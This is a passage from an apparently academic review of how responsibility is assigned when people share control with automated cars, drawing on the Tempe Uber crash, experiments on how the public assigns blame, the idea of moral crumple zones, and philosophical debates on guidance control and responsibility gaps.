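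The order of the cascade scores has a different meaning. The managers' low score suggests that they were poorly prepared to be responsible for the car, not that they contributed less to the crash. An assessor who added this score to the managers' causal score would be mixing how poorly prepared they were with how much they contributed.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the automation. It then listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It listed Herzberg's crossing, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's weak oversight last. This order resembles the ranking for a single crossing, but the board did not calculate it from a formula. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company.

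### Comparing Tempe with two Tesla crashes

Calvert and colleagues had already analysed this crash using the board's preliminary report. They compared it with the 2016 Florida crash, in which a Tesla hit a lorry, and a May 2018 crash in California, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car and the Tesla's driver suffered minor injuries. They treated all three cars as level 2 because a person had to supervise them, although the board thought Uber intended its system to reach level 4.

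On tracking, the researchers argue that a car should brake or swerve for an obstacle in its path for moral, social and legal reasons. None of the cars did so adequately, and the paper concludes that none was under meaningful human control. The cause of the California crash was still unknown, and the researchers had to rely on police statements in the media, which suggested that the car may have followed unclear road markings.

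A crash alone is weak evidence about tracking, and Calvert and colleagues seem less certain in their text than in their summary table. The table lists "no" for the driver, but in the text they allow that the cars may "in some sense" have tracked the driver's reasons. Two of the co-authors, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, had argued elsewhere that the Florida car followed its driver's near intentions but not his wish to arrive safely. That distinction describes the Tempe crash better than a single yes or no.

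The final report gives stronger evidence that the Tempe car failed to track the reason to protect pedestrians. The software kept tracking Herzberg, although the researchers had understood from the preliminary report that it classified her as an anomaly and ignored her. But it discarded her earlier positions each time its classification of her changed, and its designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian. This general limitation of the design would have affected other pedestrians too.

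The final report also affects the paper's finding that neither drivers nor designers met the tracing condition. The researchers were unsure how well the drivers had been trained. The board later ruled out the operator's lack of knowledge as a factor in the Tempe crash, so the argument that she failed the condition has to rest on the practical half of understanding, the ability to supervise the car well. The researchers also suggested that human drivers might not have prevented these crashes even if they had been in control, but the board found that an attentive operator in Tempe probably would have had time to react.

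The case against the designers also changes, because it rested mainly on manufacturers' disclaimers to customers, and Uber's operator was an employee. The company was therefore responsible for training and checking her as well as for designing the car. Its lack of a safety plan and its rare video checks are stronger evidence that it did not take its own responsibility seriously than a disclaimer would be. But this evidence counts mainly against the managers, whom the paper does not assess separately from the designers.

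## How people assign blame when control is shared

After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, although by several measures the company had at least as large a part in it. Prosecutors have to consider the law and the evidence as well as control, so their decision doesn't show how other people would assign blame. To find that out, psychologists have described crashes to members of the public and asked whom they blame.

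### When both drivers make the same mistake

Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) report five experiments in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about cars with two drivers, each either a human or a machine. The primary driver drove, while the secondary driver monitored and was supposed to correct mistakes. In a *missed intervention*, the primary driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the secondary driver did not swerve, and the pedestrian died. In a *bad intervention*, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into a pedestrian.

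The 2018 preprint *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* gives the average ratings for missed interventions in its first experiment, which had 786 American participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

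| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Blame for primary | Blame for secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Either driver could have saved the pedestrian by swerving, so Chockler and Halpern's formula would give both a score of 1 in every row. Participants blamed the two drivers about equally when both were human or both were machines. But they blamed a machine 11 to 15 points less when it shared the car with a human than with another machine.

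A general reluctance to blame machines cannot explain much of this. In the second experiment, participants gave the same rating, 76, to a machine driving alone and a human driving alone. When a secondary driver intervened badly, they rated it 78 if it was a machine and 83 if it was a human. Participants also rated humans and machines as about equally competent. Awad and Levine do not settle on an explanation, but suggest that people may be unsure what kind of thing an automated driver is.

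The extra blame for humans after a missed intervention varied greatly between the experiments:

| Experiment | Participants analysed | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short descriptions | 17 points |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short descriptions | 17 points |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Dilemmas with one or five pedestrians at risk | 4 points |
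| 4 | 375 online workers | Imitation news articles | 11 points |
| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US | Imitation news articles | 3 points |

The last two experiments had the same design, so the fall from 11 points to 3 is probably due to differences between the participants. The representative sample was older, with a median age of 49, compared with 32 or 33 in the first three experiments.

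Awad and Levine warn that when both drivers make mistakes, juries may absolve manufacturers too readily, and so put too little pressure on them to improve their cars. The fifth experiment only weakly supports this concern, because its participants still gave the machine about 66 points out of 100, only slightly less than the human.

### When the driver was in no state to react

Those stories gave participants no particular reason to think the human was unable to swerve. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, tested whether people excuse a driver whose ability to avoid a crash is reduced. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each person one of five stories. In every story, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets an unfamiliar situation and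 asks its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to take over, and the car crashes.

In one version, Robyn was watching the road. In the others, Robyn was looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated Robyn's awareness of the situation and ability to take control, then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were for the crash.

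From the published coefficients, we calculate that participants rated a distracted Robyn about 46 points lower on awareness and 35 points lower on ability, but they did not hold Robyn less responsible. With awareness and ability held constant, they rated a distracted Robyn about 15 points more responsible, although the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 32 points. In the model, the car's responsibility was 65 points lower than Robyn's, and the manufacturer's was 56 points lower than Robyn's.

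Ratings of ability hardly predicted ratings of responsibility. Participants who rated Robyn's ability 10 points higher gave Robyn about 0.7 points more responsibility (99 per cent confidence interval −0.7 to 2.3). If responsibility had risen point for point with ability, the difference would have been 10 points.

Blaming a driver who decides to read the news is easy to defend, because the driver has chosen to become less able to react, much as the drunk driver in the standard example of tracing chose to drink. Blaming a driver whose mind wandered just as much is harder to defend, yet the ratings for deliberate and accidental distraction did not clearly differ. Participants gave similar arguments in both cases, so they may not have paid attention to the distinction. The length of the distraction also made no clear difference, but in the story about a long daydream, as printed, Robyn stopped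 paying attention for only "a few seconds".

The question's wording may also have raised Robyn's score. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. A participant who gave Robyn 90 may have meant only that supervising the car was Robyn's job.

Participants' written reasons suggest that many were thinking of the driver's job of supervising a partially automated car. They argued that drivers commit to supervising when they buy or use one, and should know from the manual what it requires. The few who mentioned human limitations, such as slow reactions, held the driver, Robyn, less responsible. The researchers had not told participants how hard it is to supervise automation for a long time, and 201 of the 250 had rarely or never driven a partially automated car.

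### When people do shift the blame

Other studies have found that people blame the driver less when a machine takes part. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), participants rated how responsible a human driver and an AI assistant were. In crashes, they rated the driver about half a standard deviation less responsible when the assistant was active than when it was inactive, and the assistant about one standard deviation more responsible.

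The assistant's rating rose much more, by about 3.5 standard deviations, when the trip ended safely. People may give machines credit more readily than blame. But they may also have partly blamed the inactive assistant for a crash it did nothing to prevent, which would have left less room for its rating to rise.

*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes research by Zhai and colleagues in which people attributed less responsibility to humans in more automated vehicles, partly because they thought the humans had less control. Zhai's team varied the automation, while Beckers and colleagues varied the driver's state in the same car, which may explain why the results for Robyn seem to conflict with this finding. Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer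 when the driver could not override the automation. People may therefore excuse a driver who has no brake pedal but still blame one who has a pedal and is too inattentive to brake in time.

Whether people blame humans or machines more depends on which cases are compared. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) contrasts Awad and Levine's result with an experiment by Franklin and colleagues, in which participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) cites another study in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally severe one caused by a human. Both results are compatible with the finding about shared control, because people could judge a machine that causes a crash more harshly than a human who does, and still blame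 the human more when the two share control and both fail.

How much people blame each party may differ from how much they think it should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a survey in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. An experiment that measures only blame could therefore miss part of what people expect from developers.

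### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how an operator with limited control can get most of the blame for a whole system's failure. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it. This can happen even if no one intends it.

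One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It emerged later that managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters that clogged before the accident.

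Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. At very steep angles, the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones.

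Elish also discusses the Tempe crash. She wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was unclear whether the operator had been looking at her phone or at a screen that monitored the car. The later evidence that the operator was streaming a television show makes her a less clear example, because she could have chosen to watch the road.

People sometimes blame the machine instead of its operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Investigators traced the fault to the software, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technician had no sign of the fault except patients' reports of pain. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. She therefore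 expects moral crumple zones mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity.

These are selected cases, so they cannot show how often operators get too much blame. They do suggest that the timing of information is one cause, which the experiments leave out. Awad and Levine gave participants the relevant facts about both drivers at once, whereas newspaper readers may hear about the operator's mistake months before they hear about a faulty design. The experiments could therefore underestimate how much blame operators get after real accidents.

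Whether an operator is in a moral crumple zone also depends on how an assessor measures control. If the operators at Three Mile Island could have prevented the meltdown by leaving the pumps on, they score 1 under Chockler and Halpern's formula. They would score much lower on a test of whether they could have understood the situation from their instruments, and Elish's argument relies on this kind of test.

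### Poor judgement or a missing promise

People who heavily blame a driver with a low grade of control may be judging badly, or the grade may leave out something they are right to count, such as a promise to supervise the car. A driver's reaction time and causal share do not show whether she made that promise. The evaluation cascade's score for duty covers whether she understands her responsibility, but not whether she accepted it freely or knew how hard it would be.

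Psychologists have reasons to expect a promise to affect blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* explains that Bertram Malle and colleagues link blame for unintended harm to both people's obligations and their capacity to prevent the harm. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) also notes the suggestion that people who neglect an obligation may later be blamed for doing so.

The experiment with Robyn cannot separate the two explanations, because Robyn was supposed to supervise in every story. A better experiment would independently vary the driver's promise and her ability to react in time. The driver would agree to watch the road in half of the stories, and the dealer would tell her she did not need to in the other half. In each half, the car would warn some drivers 10 seconds before the crash and others half a second before, and participants would learn that nobody can react in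 half a second. The table uses invented numbers to show what blame ratings might look like under four explanations.

| What people count | Promised, could react | Promised, could not | No promise, could react | No promise, could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability only | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Promise only | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 80 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Beckers and colleagues collected data for only the first two columns. The high ratings they found for both able and less able drivers fit either the second row or the fourth.

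The experiment should also vary what the driver knew separately from what she could do. Beckers and colleagues changed both at once, since distraction lowered Robyn's awareness and ability. In a new set of stories, some drivers would know that the car often fails to detect stationary vehicles and others would not, but all would have the same warning time and working brakes. Any difference in blame would then come from knowledge, not from causal influence.

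These ratings would show which factors affect how much blame people assign, but not whether those factors should matter. Researchers could test this without relying on their own moral views by asking participants beforehand which factors should matter. A participant who says that nobody deserves blame for a crash they could not prevent, and then gives 80 to a driver who had half a second's warning, has judged badly by their own standard. If a participant says that a promise should matter and gives lower ratings when there is no promise, they have been consistent, and an assessor would have a reason to record promises alongside the grade.

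Both explanations could be partly right. Participants might reasonably hold the driver to the promise but forget that the driver didn't know how hard it would be to keep. To test this, the researchers could show half of the participants evidence that people who supervise automation soon start to miss things. If those participants blamed the driver less than the others, not knowing about this limit of human attention would explain part of the original blame. The remaining blame could still come from the promise.

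The same approach could test why machines get less blame when they share control. One possible reason is that a human can promise to watch the road, while software can't. Researchers could tell participants that the manufacturer has publicly guaranteed that its car will correct any driver error. If participants then blamed the manufacturer as much as the human after a missed intervention, the original difference would probably have come from the promise, not from a bias in favour of machines.

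## Whether a grade of control can settle moral responsibility

Ratings of blame show what people think about a crash, but people can be wrong about who deserves blame. A grade of control might seem to offer a more objective answer. If a car's engineer scores 4 for control and its driver scores 2, it is tempting to conclude that the engineer is more responsible for what the car does. The argument has four steps:

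1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over what led to it, and knew or should have known what they were doing.
2. Control and knowledge come in degrees.
3. Grades of control measure these degrees.
4. Therefore, the higher a person's grade, the more responsible they are.

Some researchers come close to saying that a grade of control can settle moral responsibility. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes a 2018 paper in which Calvert and colleagues say that, to the extent that a car fully responds to its drivers' intentions, the drivers are fully responsible for what it does.

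### Guidance control

The Delft researchers took their idea of control from Fischer and Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Fischer and Ravizza use "mechanism" for the process that leads to a person's action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving. A person has *guidance control* over an action if the mechanism responds to reasons and is the person's own.

To be responsive to reasons, a person acting from that mechanism must recognise relevant reasons in many circumstances and act on them in at least some. Someone with an irresistible addiction fails this test because no good reason would make them stop. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that the separate requirement of ownership can reduce the responsibility of people who act under the influence of drugs, brainwashing or manipulation.

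Guidance control does not require the power to change the outcome. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, Sally turns right in a driving school car that has a second set of controls. Her instructor does nothing, but would have steered the car to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally could not have made the car go left, yet she guided it to the right as she would have in an ordinary car.

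Operators who supervise a car usually go wrong by failing to act, and the power to change the outcome matters more in such cases. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a man on a beach who decides not to swim out to a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have stopped him. They hold that he is not responsible for failing to save the child, although he may be responsible for not trying. By the same reasoning, a driver who sees a van ahead and chooses not to brake is not responsible for failing to stop the car if the brakes had already failed, although she may still deserve blame for her choice. A test of whether she could have stopped in time is therefore relevant to her responsibility for the crash, but not to how badly she chose.

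Kozlovski notes that tracking corresponds to responding to reasons, and tracing to ownership. But Fischer and Ravizza apply both conditions to one person. With an automated car, the whole system of car, people and road responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave open whether the people whose reasons this system tracks also meet the tracing condition. A car might track the lawmakers' reasons perfectly while only its engineers understand how it works. A high tracking score for that car would not measure the guidance control of either group.

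### Degrees of responsibility

Fischer and Ravizza mainly describe a threshold that a person must reach to be responsible at all. In 2013, the philosophers Justin Coates and Philip Swenson extended the theory to explain why some people are more responsible than others. They proposed that a person's responsibility depends on how well they can recognise and react to reasons. A person is more reactive if a smaller change in circumstances would have led them to act on a good reason.

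Suppose two drivers, Anna and Ben, are reading messages when their cars drift towards a cyclist. Anna would have looked up if the car had beeped softly, but Ben would have looked up only if a passenger had screamed. On Coates and Swenson's view, Anna is more responsible for not looking up, because less would have had to change for her to look up.

Chockler and Halpern also count imagined changes, but they count those needed for the driver's action to decide the outcome, whereas Coates and Swenson consider those needed for the driver to act. If looking up would have been enough to prevent each crash, Anna and Ben both have a causal score of 1, despite the difference between them.

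Dana Nelkin objected in 2016 that even a very precise measure of how people respond to reasons would leave out how difficult it was to do the right thing and how much the person had to sacrifice, which also affect blame and praise. A third driver, Cara, would have looked up in exactly the same circumstances as Anna, but finds it much harder to concentrate after two hours on an empty motorway. Cara seems to deserve less blame than Anna if both fail to look up, and more praise if both look up and save the cyclist.

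If Nelkin is right, difficulty lowers blame and raises praise, so no single number can represent both. None of the proposed grades measures difficulty directly. An assessor could measure a driver's mental workload, for instance by heart rate, but this would not include what the driver gave up. A driver who must lose a day's pay to avoid driving while tired makes a larger sacrifice than one who can stay at home without losing pay.

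### From a condition to an amount

Even a perfect measure of control and knowledge would not settle how much responsibility a given amount of either brings. Suppose a car warns its driver 8 seconds before the driver must take over. One driver can take over in 2 seconds and another in 3, but both ignore the warning because they want to finish a film. The faster driver has more control, but both have enough to take over in time, so it is hard to see why the faster one should get more blame.

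People with the same grade of control can also deserve very different amounts of blame. Two drivers might both score 5 on every aspect of the evaluation cascade, but one hits a cyclist through a moment's carelessness and the other does it on purpose.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues accept this limit. In their theory, a good grade only makes someone a suitable candidate for responsibility.

An assessor also has to check for what philosophers call defeaters, facts that prevent blame even when someone has caused harm. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) distinguishes three kinds.

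| Defeater | Meaning | Example | Would a grade of control reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | A more important duty required the action | A driver hits a parked car to avoid a child | No |
| Excuse | Something about the situation makes blame unfair | A driver faints without warning | Sometimes |
| Exemption | The person cannot respond to moral reasons well enough | A small child releases the handbrake | Possibly, as a low score for duty |

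The driver who hit the parked car had excellent control and knew exactly what she was doing. The argument from grades implies that she is highly responsible for the damage, which is true in a sense, but she did nothing wrong.

### Low control as the result of a choice

Suppose three drivers fail to brake for a cyclist, and none of them could have reacted in time. Priya had picked up her phone. Tom had fainted for the first time. Lena had also fainted, but her doctor had told her not to drive because this might happen. A measure of what they could do at the moment of the crash gives them all the same low grade, but only Tom has a good excuse.

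Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that Priya and Lena bear indirect responsibility, like the drunk driver who chose to drink. They lacked direct control when the cyclist appeared, but they could have prevented the crash by choosing differently earlier. The assessor should therefore also grade the drivers' control at the time of that earlier choice. When Priya picked up her phone, she was alert, had her hands free and knew the rule against it.

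It can be hard to find an earlier choice to grade. The philosopher Manuel Vargas has argued that people often could not have foreseen what their earlier choices would lead to. A driver who comes to trust a reliable car over several months may never decide to stop watching the road. If nobody told her that this tends to happen, it is unclear when she should have acted differently.

Someone else may also have made the earlier choice. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a factory where safety officers and managers neglect some crucial safety measures, and a machine fails and injures a worker. The people running the machine were involved but are excused because safety measures were not their job. The officers and managers are indirectly to blame, although they may have been nowhere near the machine. An operator's low grade can therefore be a reason to investigate whoever designed the job, trained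 the operator or decided that one person was enough.

### Duties that come with a role

Being responsible can mean several things. Kozlovski distinguishes three:

- *Accountability*: it is fair to blame or praise the person.
- *Answerability*: the person is in a position to explain and justify what happened.
- *Attributability*: the action reflects the person's own values.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" to mean something closer to what Kozlovski calls answerability, so an assessor who reports that someone is "accountable" should say which meaning they intend.

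Kozlovski discusses Herbert, an executive who makes a company's hiring decisions. A computer program recommends that he reject an applicant called April. The program is biased against Black women, but it has official accreditation and Herbert has good reason to trust it. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination in any of the three senses, because he did not know about it, cannot explain why the program did it, and does not share the values behind it.

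Baum and colleagues treat answerability as a duty to give an account, which a person has even without a good explanation. They argue that some roles carry a duty to guard against certain kinds of harm, as a surgeon's does during an operation. When such harm occurs, the people it affects can demand an answer. On this view, Herbert probably owes April an answer, because preventing discrimination is part of his job. He might justify what he did, offer an excuse or apologise. He deserves blame only if he has neither a justification nor an excuse.

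This duty to answer is "strict": it applies even to someone who did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable unless they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener. Someone who could not foresee a particular accident may still have had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against accidents of that kind, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the same reasons.

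A car company's head of safety could therefore be answerable for a crash despite scoring 0 for operational control and having only a small causal share in it. But a company could exploit this idea by giving a powerless operator the title of supervisor and then demanding that the operator answer for everything the car does. Baum and colleagues try to avoid this by requiring people to have real oversight, not just oversight on paper. They think an owner should not put a system into use if nobody can properly oversee it. A grade of control can help by showing whether the operator was able to do the job that the title describes.

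### Why one person's share need not reduce another's

*Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) argues that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends on facts about that person, the outcome and the relationship between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. It calls it a fallacy to assume that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide up. Suppose investigators blame a driver for a crash and then discover that the manufacturer also behaved badly. The driver's lawyer would commit this fallacy by arguing that part of the blame now moves to the manufacturer.

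The discovery can still matter if it changes what we know about the driver. If the manufacturer hid a fault in the brakes, she could not have known about it, which may excuse her. But learning that the manufacturer ignored complaints about a camera that would have caught her reading messages does not make her decision to read them any less bad.

Baum and colleagues apply this idea to AI systems. If a system leaks confidential work, the person who set its rules and the company that built it may each be fully answerable. An assessor should therefore not lower an operator's responsibility just because another agent has a higher grade of control. Causal shares that need not add up to one fit this view better than percentages do, although they still measure only causation. Compensation is different because the total owed is fixed.

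### Which kind of reason a car should track

The Delft researchers use "reason" for anything that can explain or justify behaviour. Veluwenkamp argues that this combines two kinds of reason. A *motivating reason* is what leads someone to act, such as a belief together with a desire. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

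Veluwenkamp thinks tracking must concern normative reasons. Even someone under hypnosis acts on beliefs and desires, so acting on motivating reasons cannot distinguish people who control their actions from people who do not. The hypnotised person lacks the ability to act on good reasons. If the tracking condition gets its plausibility from theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, it has to concern the same kind of reason as those theories do.

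This affects what a tracking score should measure. In the interviews with Tesla drivers, Suryana and colleagues checked whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Suppose a driver in a hurry wants to stay half a second behind the car in front. A car that keeps a safe distance would score badly on this test even though it follows the better reason. The proximity scale does not solve the problem, because both near reasons, such as those about a driver's next turn, and distant ones, such as those about her career, can be good or bad.

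Kozlovski objects that a car that tracked only normative reasons might interfere too much. If its owner tells it to run over a neighbour's flower bed, it should refuse. But suppose a gambling addict tells it to take him to a casino, where he plans to lose the money he saved for his child's education. This is a terrible decision, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Designers could prevent such refusals by limiting in advance what the car evaluates, for instance by excluding its passengers' destinations. Veluwenkamp could also reply that people's right to choose where they go is itself a good reason for the car to obey.

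Good reasons do not always favour one option. Kozlovski uses Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they are not equal, because a slightly higher salary in law would not settle the choice. He therefore doubts that designers could give each reason a numerical "proximity value". Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted only to rank the reasons, but the objection applies directly to formulas that turn people's reasons into scores. If it is reasonable either to wait behind a cyclist or to pass with a wide gap, a difference of 0.05 between the two scores may reflect only the choice of formula.

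### Reasons that everyone shares

If Veluwenkamp is right about normative reasons, there is a further problem. Some reasons are *agent-relative*, meaning they refer to the person who has them. For example, a man may have a reason to visit a woman because she is his mother. Other reasons are *agent-neutral*. If he should visit her because it would create happiness, anyone whose visit would create as much happiness has the same reason. Classical utilitarianism holds that people should do whatever produces the most happiness, so on that view all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

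Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons the system follows are supposed to be in control of it.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, they do not belong to one person rather than another, so tracking cannot show who is responsible.
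4. Meaningful human control is therefore incompatible with theories on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

When a car brakes to save a child's life, it responds to a reason that the driver, the engineer and the regulator all share, so its response does not single out any of them.

He defends the first premise by separating two worries about responsibility gaps. One is that nobody is responsible for some harm, and the other is that we cannot find out who is. If an autonomous weapon were required only to always minimise casualties, and it killed someone unjustly, that requirement would give us no way to tell who was responsible.

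Veluwenkamp describes three ways out:

- *Deny that all reasons are agent-neutral.* This would rule out utilitarianism and many similar theories, which is a high price for a principle of engineering design.
- *Track motivating reasons instead.* These always belong to someone in particular, because they are states of that person's mind. But meaningful human control would lose the support of theories like Fischer and Ravizza's.
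- *Stop using tracking to assign responsibility.* A system should still track the relevant reasons, but only tracing would determine who is responsible.

He finds the last option the most plausible. If he is right, a tracking score measures how well a system behaves, and only the tracing score helps to identify who should answer for its behavior. The sum of the two scores, which Calvert and Mecacci used, would then be even harder to interpret.

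Baum and colleagues reply that roles can connect shared reasons to particular people. Perhaps everyone has a reason to protect confidential research, but the leader of a research group has a specific duty to do so because of her position. If her AI assistant follows her instructions about confidentiality, it tracks a reason that is hers in that role. Baum and colleagues accept that this answer works only when someone has such a role.

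The answer could also apply to the car and the child. The driver has to watch the road, the engineer has to make sure that the car detects children, and the regulator has to check that the engineer has done so. But the assessor learns these duties from job descriptions and the law, not from observing that the car brakes, so the tracking score adds little to identifying who is responsible.

### Missing control instead of missing responsibility

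Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have argued since 2023 that responsibility gaps do not exist. They define a gap as a situation in which a system did something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human. They think this is a contradiction, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it to someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also try to explain why so many people believe in responsibility gaps. Sometimes a crash is nobody's fault, but people mistakenly assume that something so bad must be somebody's fault. At other times, someone is indirectly to blame, but people consider only those who were nearby. People may also compare the machine with an adult human. The philosopher Robert Sparrow observed that if a soldier did what an autonomous weapon might do, the soldier would face a charge of war crimes.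 Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a young child is a better comparison, since we don't think any blame is missing when a child too young to know better causes harm.

They believe that the real problem is a *control gap*, in which a system's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. They define moral control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap because alcohol reduces this ability and exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes does not have one, no matter how bad the result is.

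Machines may have to meet a higher standard than people, because we might forgive a flaw that is part of being human but not the same flaw in a product that engineers could improve. The people who design, build and regulate a system therefore have a duty to close its control gaps. They can give operators better control, or reduce the risk so that less control is needed, such as by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

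A control gap can exist long before anyone gets hurt. Uber's test cars probably had one well before the crash in Tempe, given the weaknesses in their software and supervision. On this view, the company failed in its duty when it put the cars on the road, and the crash also made it indirectly to blame for a death.

### Replies from those who believe in the gap

The supposed contradiction depends on how a responsibility gap is defined. The overview *Responsibility Gaps*, for example, defines a gap as just a mismatch between the responsibility we can attribute and our intuitions. Such a mismatch is not contradictory, although the intuitions may be mistaken. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge that other useful definitions exist and say their argument applies only to gaps in which responsibility itself is missing.

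Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject "deflationism", their name for the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem. Only one of their four gaps concerns blame, so finding someone to blame would not close the others. Even if an engineer is clearly to blame for a faulty diagnosis, the doctor may be unable to explain it to the patient. Veluwenkamp himself later proposed, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". These retain part of what defenders of the original idea wanted to keep.

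Another reply concerns the people harmed. Santoni de Sio and colleagues argue that human responsibility helps prevent justified anger among victims and a wider distrust of technology. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of what happened to them when nobody is to blame. Even if a crash was simply an accident, a victim's family could reasonably want someone to explain what went wrong and what will change. They would get this from a duty to answer that applies even when nobody is at fault, but not from the absence of a control gap.

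The two sides recommend many of the same things. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list meaningful human control as one way to close a control gap, and Baum and colleagues say they aim to close one. Veluwenkamp also points out that even if there were no responsibility gaps, we would need meaningful human control to make sure that the right person has control. An engineer can therefore use a grade to improve a car without deciding which side is right.

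### Excuses, comparisons and design faults

A low grade of control can support an excuse. If a driver had 2 seconds to react and tests show that alert, trained drivers in the same car need at least 4, it would be unfair to blame her for failing to prevent the crash. The assessor still has to check that she did not cause the shortage of time herself, for instance by covering the car's warning light. A high grade does not establish blame, because a driver who needed only 1 of those 2 seconds could have prevented the crash but might have had a justification or another excuse.

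Grades can also help compare people with the same duties when other relevant facts are similar. Suppose two operators supervise identical cars and both miss the same obstacle. One has practised for a week with cars that were deliberately made to fail, and the other has only watched a short video. If they were equally tired and well-meaning, the trained operator probably deserves more blame.

Comparing an operator with a manufacturer is harder, because their duties differ and the measures may disagree, as they did for the crash in Tempe. An assessor could instead compare each person with what their role requires. For example, a safety manager who needs to understand the car at level 4 but scores 2 falls short, while an operator who needs level 3 and scores 3 meets the requirement. This comparison needs only an ordinal scale, if someone has set the required levels beforehand. But the manager's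 shortfall is not necessarily her fault, since the company may have refused to train her.

People can find design faults without deciding who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and colleagues expect people to use the concept of meaningful human control both to evaluate existing systems and to design new ones. If 50 ordinary drivers try a new car and 45 of them cannot say when it will hand back control, the design has a problem whether or not anyone would be to blame for a crash.

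The test can also change who is responsible later. Before the test, the designers might have had an excuse for not knowing that drivers would be confused, but they lose that excuse if they read the results and sell the car unchanged.

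## Whether courts and laws can use such grades

Courts have to decide who pays for a crash or goes to prison for it, even when philosophers disagree about who is responsible. Laws deal with control in two main ways. Some set a threshold that determines whether the person in the driving seat is legally responsible for the driving, while others let a judge or jury divide fault into percentages. Grades of control are more like percentages, but they could also help lawmakers decide where to set a threshold.

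### Who answers for the driving

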